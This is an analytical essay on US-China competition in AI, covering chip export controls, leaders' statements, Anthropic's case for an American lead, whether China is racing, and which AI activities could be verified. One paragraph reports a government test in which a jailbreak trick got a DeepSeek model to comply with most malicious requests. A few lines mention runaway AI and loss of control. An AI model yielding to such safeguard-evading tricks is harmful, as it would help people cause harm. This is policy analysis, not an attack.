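Washington's main policy has been to limit China's supply of chips. The first Trump administration pressed the Netherlands to withhold the most advanced chip-making machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and a wider range of chip-making equipment. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that manufacturers made perhaps a hundred times as many of them (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025).

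The policy has wavered. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the second Trump administration allowed some sales of H200 chips, then tightened restrictions again just before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026. Allowing those sales shows that the government was not planning strictly for the worst case.

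Trump's own statements express confidence more than fear. On 26 September, after a three-day summit with Xi in Washington, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said people who wanted brakes were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot", and he likened their warnings to other "hoaxes". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that he also rejected working with China on AI: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

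By November Trump had softened a little. He told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). He still opposed "any form of robust regulation". Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026) report in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* that he also vowed to resist "globalist" efforts to regulate AI.

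Trump says that China is far behind in AI and treats the American lead as something to protect, whereas a worst-case planner would assume that China was level or slightly ahead. His position fits a desire for the first-mover prize better than it fits suspicion of China. A president who thinks the danger from AI is a hoax also sees little to gain from mutual restraint, so proof that China would hold back might not change his mind.

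Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sounded more aware of the security dilemma. On 10 November he said that a new dialogue with China should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, but warned against illusions about their differences.

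### Anthropic's case for a lead

The fear of China is much clearer in Anthropic's paper *2028*, published in May 2026. It gives three reasons for democracies to stay ahead.

1. **Repression.** Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and enforce orders. Powerful AI could do much of that work.
2. **Military power.** If a Chinese company had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to break into American infrastructure.
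3. **Safety.** In a close race, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them.

Anthropic supports the third point with evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. When an American government centre used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures are evidence of weaker safeguards, but not that suspicion is the cause, since a company with few chips and little money might neglect safety even if it trusted everyone.

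The paper's goal is for American AI to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China's by 2028. To get there, the United States would stop Chinese companies from smuggling chips, renting restricted chips abroad, and training their models on the answers of American models. It would also promote American AI in other countries. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but thinks the talks will go best if the United States is well ahead.

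In its third reason, Anthropic accepts much of the suspicion argument, because it expects a close race to make developers careless. It proposes a lead so large that the rival causes no alarm. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer with a large lead can take more precautions without losing the race. But Anthropic's paper also predicts that a large lead would give Washington leverage over Beijing and that an "overwhelming AI advantage" would deter aggression. A Chinese official who read this would have good reason to want to close the gap.

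People can also fear what the Chinese Communist Party would do with a lead in AI without assuming the worst. Anthropic cites the surveillance of ethnic minorities in Xinjiang and the Chinese military's use of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The company also has a commercial interest in weakening Chinese competitors. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they are based, which loses it customers but also makes its models harder to copy.

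### Is China racing?

China's official plans aim both to build the most capable AI before anyone else and to get existing AI into as many factories, offices and public services as possible, but they give more detail on the second aim. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The targets in its "AI+" plan of August 2025 are for adoption, with AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

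Xi has also spoken about both. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, he told senior officials to "face up to the gap" in basic theory and core technologies and to "firmly seize the initiative in AI". Chhabra quoted these remarks as a sign that China means to overtake the United States, but he also testified that China was "doubling down on AI diffusion, playing the cards it has". In Shenzhen, Xi called AI and the digital economy "engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged other leaders to use AI to upgrade their industries.

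Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They find that, in public at least, it is not obviously talking or acting as if it wanted to get there before the United States. China could have a secret project, just as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for two decades. But building superintelligence would require an enormous number of chips, which are harder to hide than biological weapons such as anthrax.

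There is also evidence on the other side, though most of it has another plausible explanation.

- **Money.** Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. Some of its largest chip programmes began before the American export controls, and a government that only wanted a strong industry might have spent as much.
- **Training abroad.** Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted American chips in South-East Asia. They want to compete at the frontier, but they may be doing it for profit.
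- **Military use.** Coordinating drones with a model that already exists is worrying, but it doesn't require a plan to build superintelligence.
- **Talk.** Rendall and colleagues point to an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to discuss superintelligence. Interest of this kind could come before a race.

The chip shortage makes all this hard to interpret. China is spreading the AI it has while trying to make better chips. A government that wanted to race but lacked the chips would probably do the same, but so might one with no interest in racing. In Ellsberg's account, the Soviet Union passed up a chance at a decisive lead, but China has had no such chance, partly because of the export controls. The controls that protect the United States therefore also prevent it from learning what China would do without them.

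### How Beijing sees American policy

Chinese observers have their own reasons for suspicion. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes continuing pressure in Washington to tighten chip controls. It notes a bill on technology controls that was moving through Congress and a White House memorandum that accused groups based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models.

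Before the September summit, some Chinese commentators and state media claimed that Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times reported. They mentioned the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July, and expected more American restrictions. Trump similarly described calls for caution as attempts to stop American progress. Kydd's theory of reassurance requires each side to recognise a friendly gesture, which is difficult if both take restraint for weakness or trickery.

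Relations between the leaders were better than this suggests. In May the two governments adopted the phrase "constructive strategic stability" to describe their relationship. One contributor to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of China specialists, thought its survival depended on whether the Trump administration stayed pragmatic. In September, foreign policy analysts still said that mutual suspicion "runs deep", and few people expected a serious agreement (Volz and Metz, 2026, *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*).

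### How a mistaken belief could come true

Rendall and colleagues fear that talk of an AI race could push China into racing. The trust dilemma described earlier shows how this could happen. Each side holds back only if it is at least 60 per cent sure that the other will, and talk of a race could lower China's confidence in American restraint below that level.

1. Washington and Beijing each start out 70 per cent sure that the other will be careful, so both are.
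2. A false report of a secret Chinese project lowers Washington's confidence to 50 per cent, and it starts to rush.
3. Beijing sees new American projects and tighter chip controls. Now almost certain that its rival is rushing, it does the same.
4. American analysts find a Chinese crash programme and conclude that the first report was right.

By the fourth step, correcting the original mistake would no longer help, because China really would be racing. This process requires a trust dilemma, which Katzke and Futerman believe the two countries face. If China would race regardless of what the United States did, the false report would only change which country started first. China would also need enough chips to respond, so its chip shortage may prevent the mistaken belief from coming true in the short run.

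The claim that the United States is in an AI race with China can reduce safety even if China never reacts to it. Critics of AI regulation in the United States, including the Trump administration, argue that rules would put the country at a disadvantage to its competitors. If this argument defeats a safety law, Americans face the extra risk whether or not China was trying to overtake them.

Some people who spread the story of a race stand to gain from it. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim examined technology companies as "power brokers" in the supposed race in *When the Chips Are Down* (2026). Rendall and colleagues cite their work for the prediction that a race would make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

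A claim can serve a company's interests and still be true. Companies also use the same claim to support different policies. Zuckerberg cited the rivalry to argue for faster innovation. Anthropic cited it in May to argue for chip controls, and Amodei cited it in September to explain why American companies could slow down only a little.

### Why a lead might still be worth keeping

Even if Rendall and colleagues are right about China's present aims, those aims could change faster than the United States could recover a lost lead. A new leader, a crisis over Taiwan or a sudden advance in AI might prompt Beijing to race. Anthropic argues that leads in AI grow by themselves, because more computing power allows more experiments, which produce better methods, and the best models help to build their successors. An American government that relaxed and later found that China was racing might be unable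 to catch up, which is a serious argument for caution even if China isn't racing now.

The strength of this argument depends on how permanent a lost lead would be. Anthropic itself dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line where one side wins for good. Without one, a country that fell behind could recover with some difficulty. But if AI soon speeds up AI research dramatically, a lead of a few months could matter for decades. Beijing can make the same argument, since American intentions may change too.

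The argument also supports keeping a lead more than it supports rushing. Western experts put the American lead at about six months, according to Volz and Metz. If American developers worked at half speed while Chinese developers matched the Americans' old pace, China would catch up in 12 months. The Americans would make six months' progress in that time and gain six extra months for safety work. If chip controls held Chinese developers to three-quarters of the Americans' old pace, catching up would take 24 months and the Americans would gain a year, the lower end of what Amodei hoped for in September.

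Chinese developers might also slow down without meaning to. Anthropic says they stay close to the frontier partly by copying American models. If so, they would have less to copy when American progress slowed, and the United States would lose less of its lead in a pause than Amodei feared. But Anthropic also describes the Chinese developers' researchers as world-class, so it is uncertain how much the developers depend on copying.

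Chip controls therefore give the United States a way to protect its lead without neglecting safety at home. But Beijing can't easily tell whether they are meant to buy time for safety or to keep China weak, and Anthropic's paper supports both interpretations.

### What the two governments could check

The INF Treaty worked because inspectors could count missiles. Outsiders can observe some parts of AI development nearly as easily, but they can't observe others without the developer's help.

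| | What a rival government can learn today | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Roughly how many advanced chips the few large manufacturers make and sell | Smuggled chips, and chips that a company rents abroad |
| **Data centres** | The location, size and approximate power supply of large sites | What the computers are doing |
| **Training runs** | Very little, unless the developer publishes it or spies find out | The size, purpose and methods of a run |
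| **Released models** | What they can do and how easily their safeguards fail | Internal models, and abilities that tests don't reveal |
| **Intentions** | Speeches, budgets and official plans | What leaders say in private or will decide later |

Chips are the natural place to start because few companies can make the best ones. But the United States already has trouble tracking its own exports. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. If each server had eight chips and cost $300,000, that would be about 67,000 chips.

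Inspections of data centres inside China would miss the models that Chinese companies train in South-East Asia. An agreement would therefore have to cover data centres that each country's companies use abroad, and the host countries would have to consent.

Training runs are the hardest to check. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly save snapshots of the model in training, so that inspectors could later test whether the developer's records of the run could have produced those snapshots. But the records would also reveal how the developer trained its model, which is the same difficulty that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. Even perfect monitoring of large runs might not be enough for long. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware.

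A country can test a rival's released models without a treaty. American testers could examine DeepSeek's model because the company had published it, but Chinese companies increasingly withhold their best models, as American companies do.

The two governments could also cooperate in ways that need little checking. Rendall and colleagues note that no state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a selfish reason to share methods of preventing that. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. An American company could publish a similar safeguard for AI without knowing what China intended, provided the method didn't also make Chinese models more powerful.

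The agreements of 2026 are more modest. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). BigGo Finance reported that Trump and Xi then agreed on "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen, but did not say what these were. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), as of mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

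An alert could stop one side from mistaking a runaway AI model for a deliberate attack. But as in Ding's model of safety warnings, it might also reveal how advanced the sender was, so each government has a reason to stay quiet. Without inspections, the other government could not tell whether silence meant that nothing had gone wrong.
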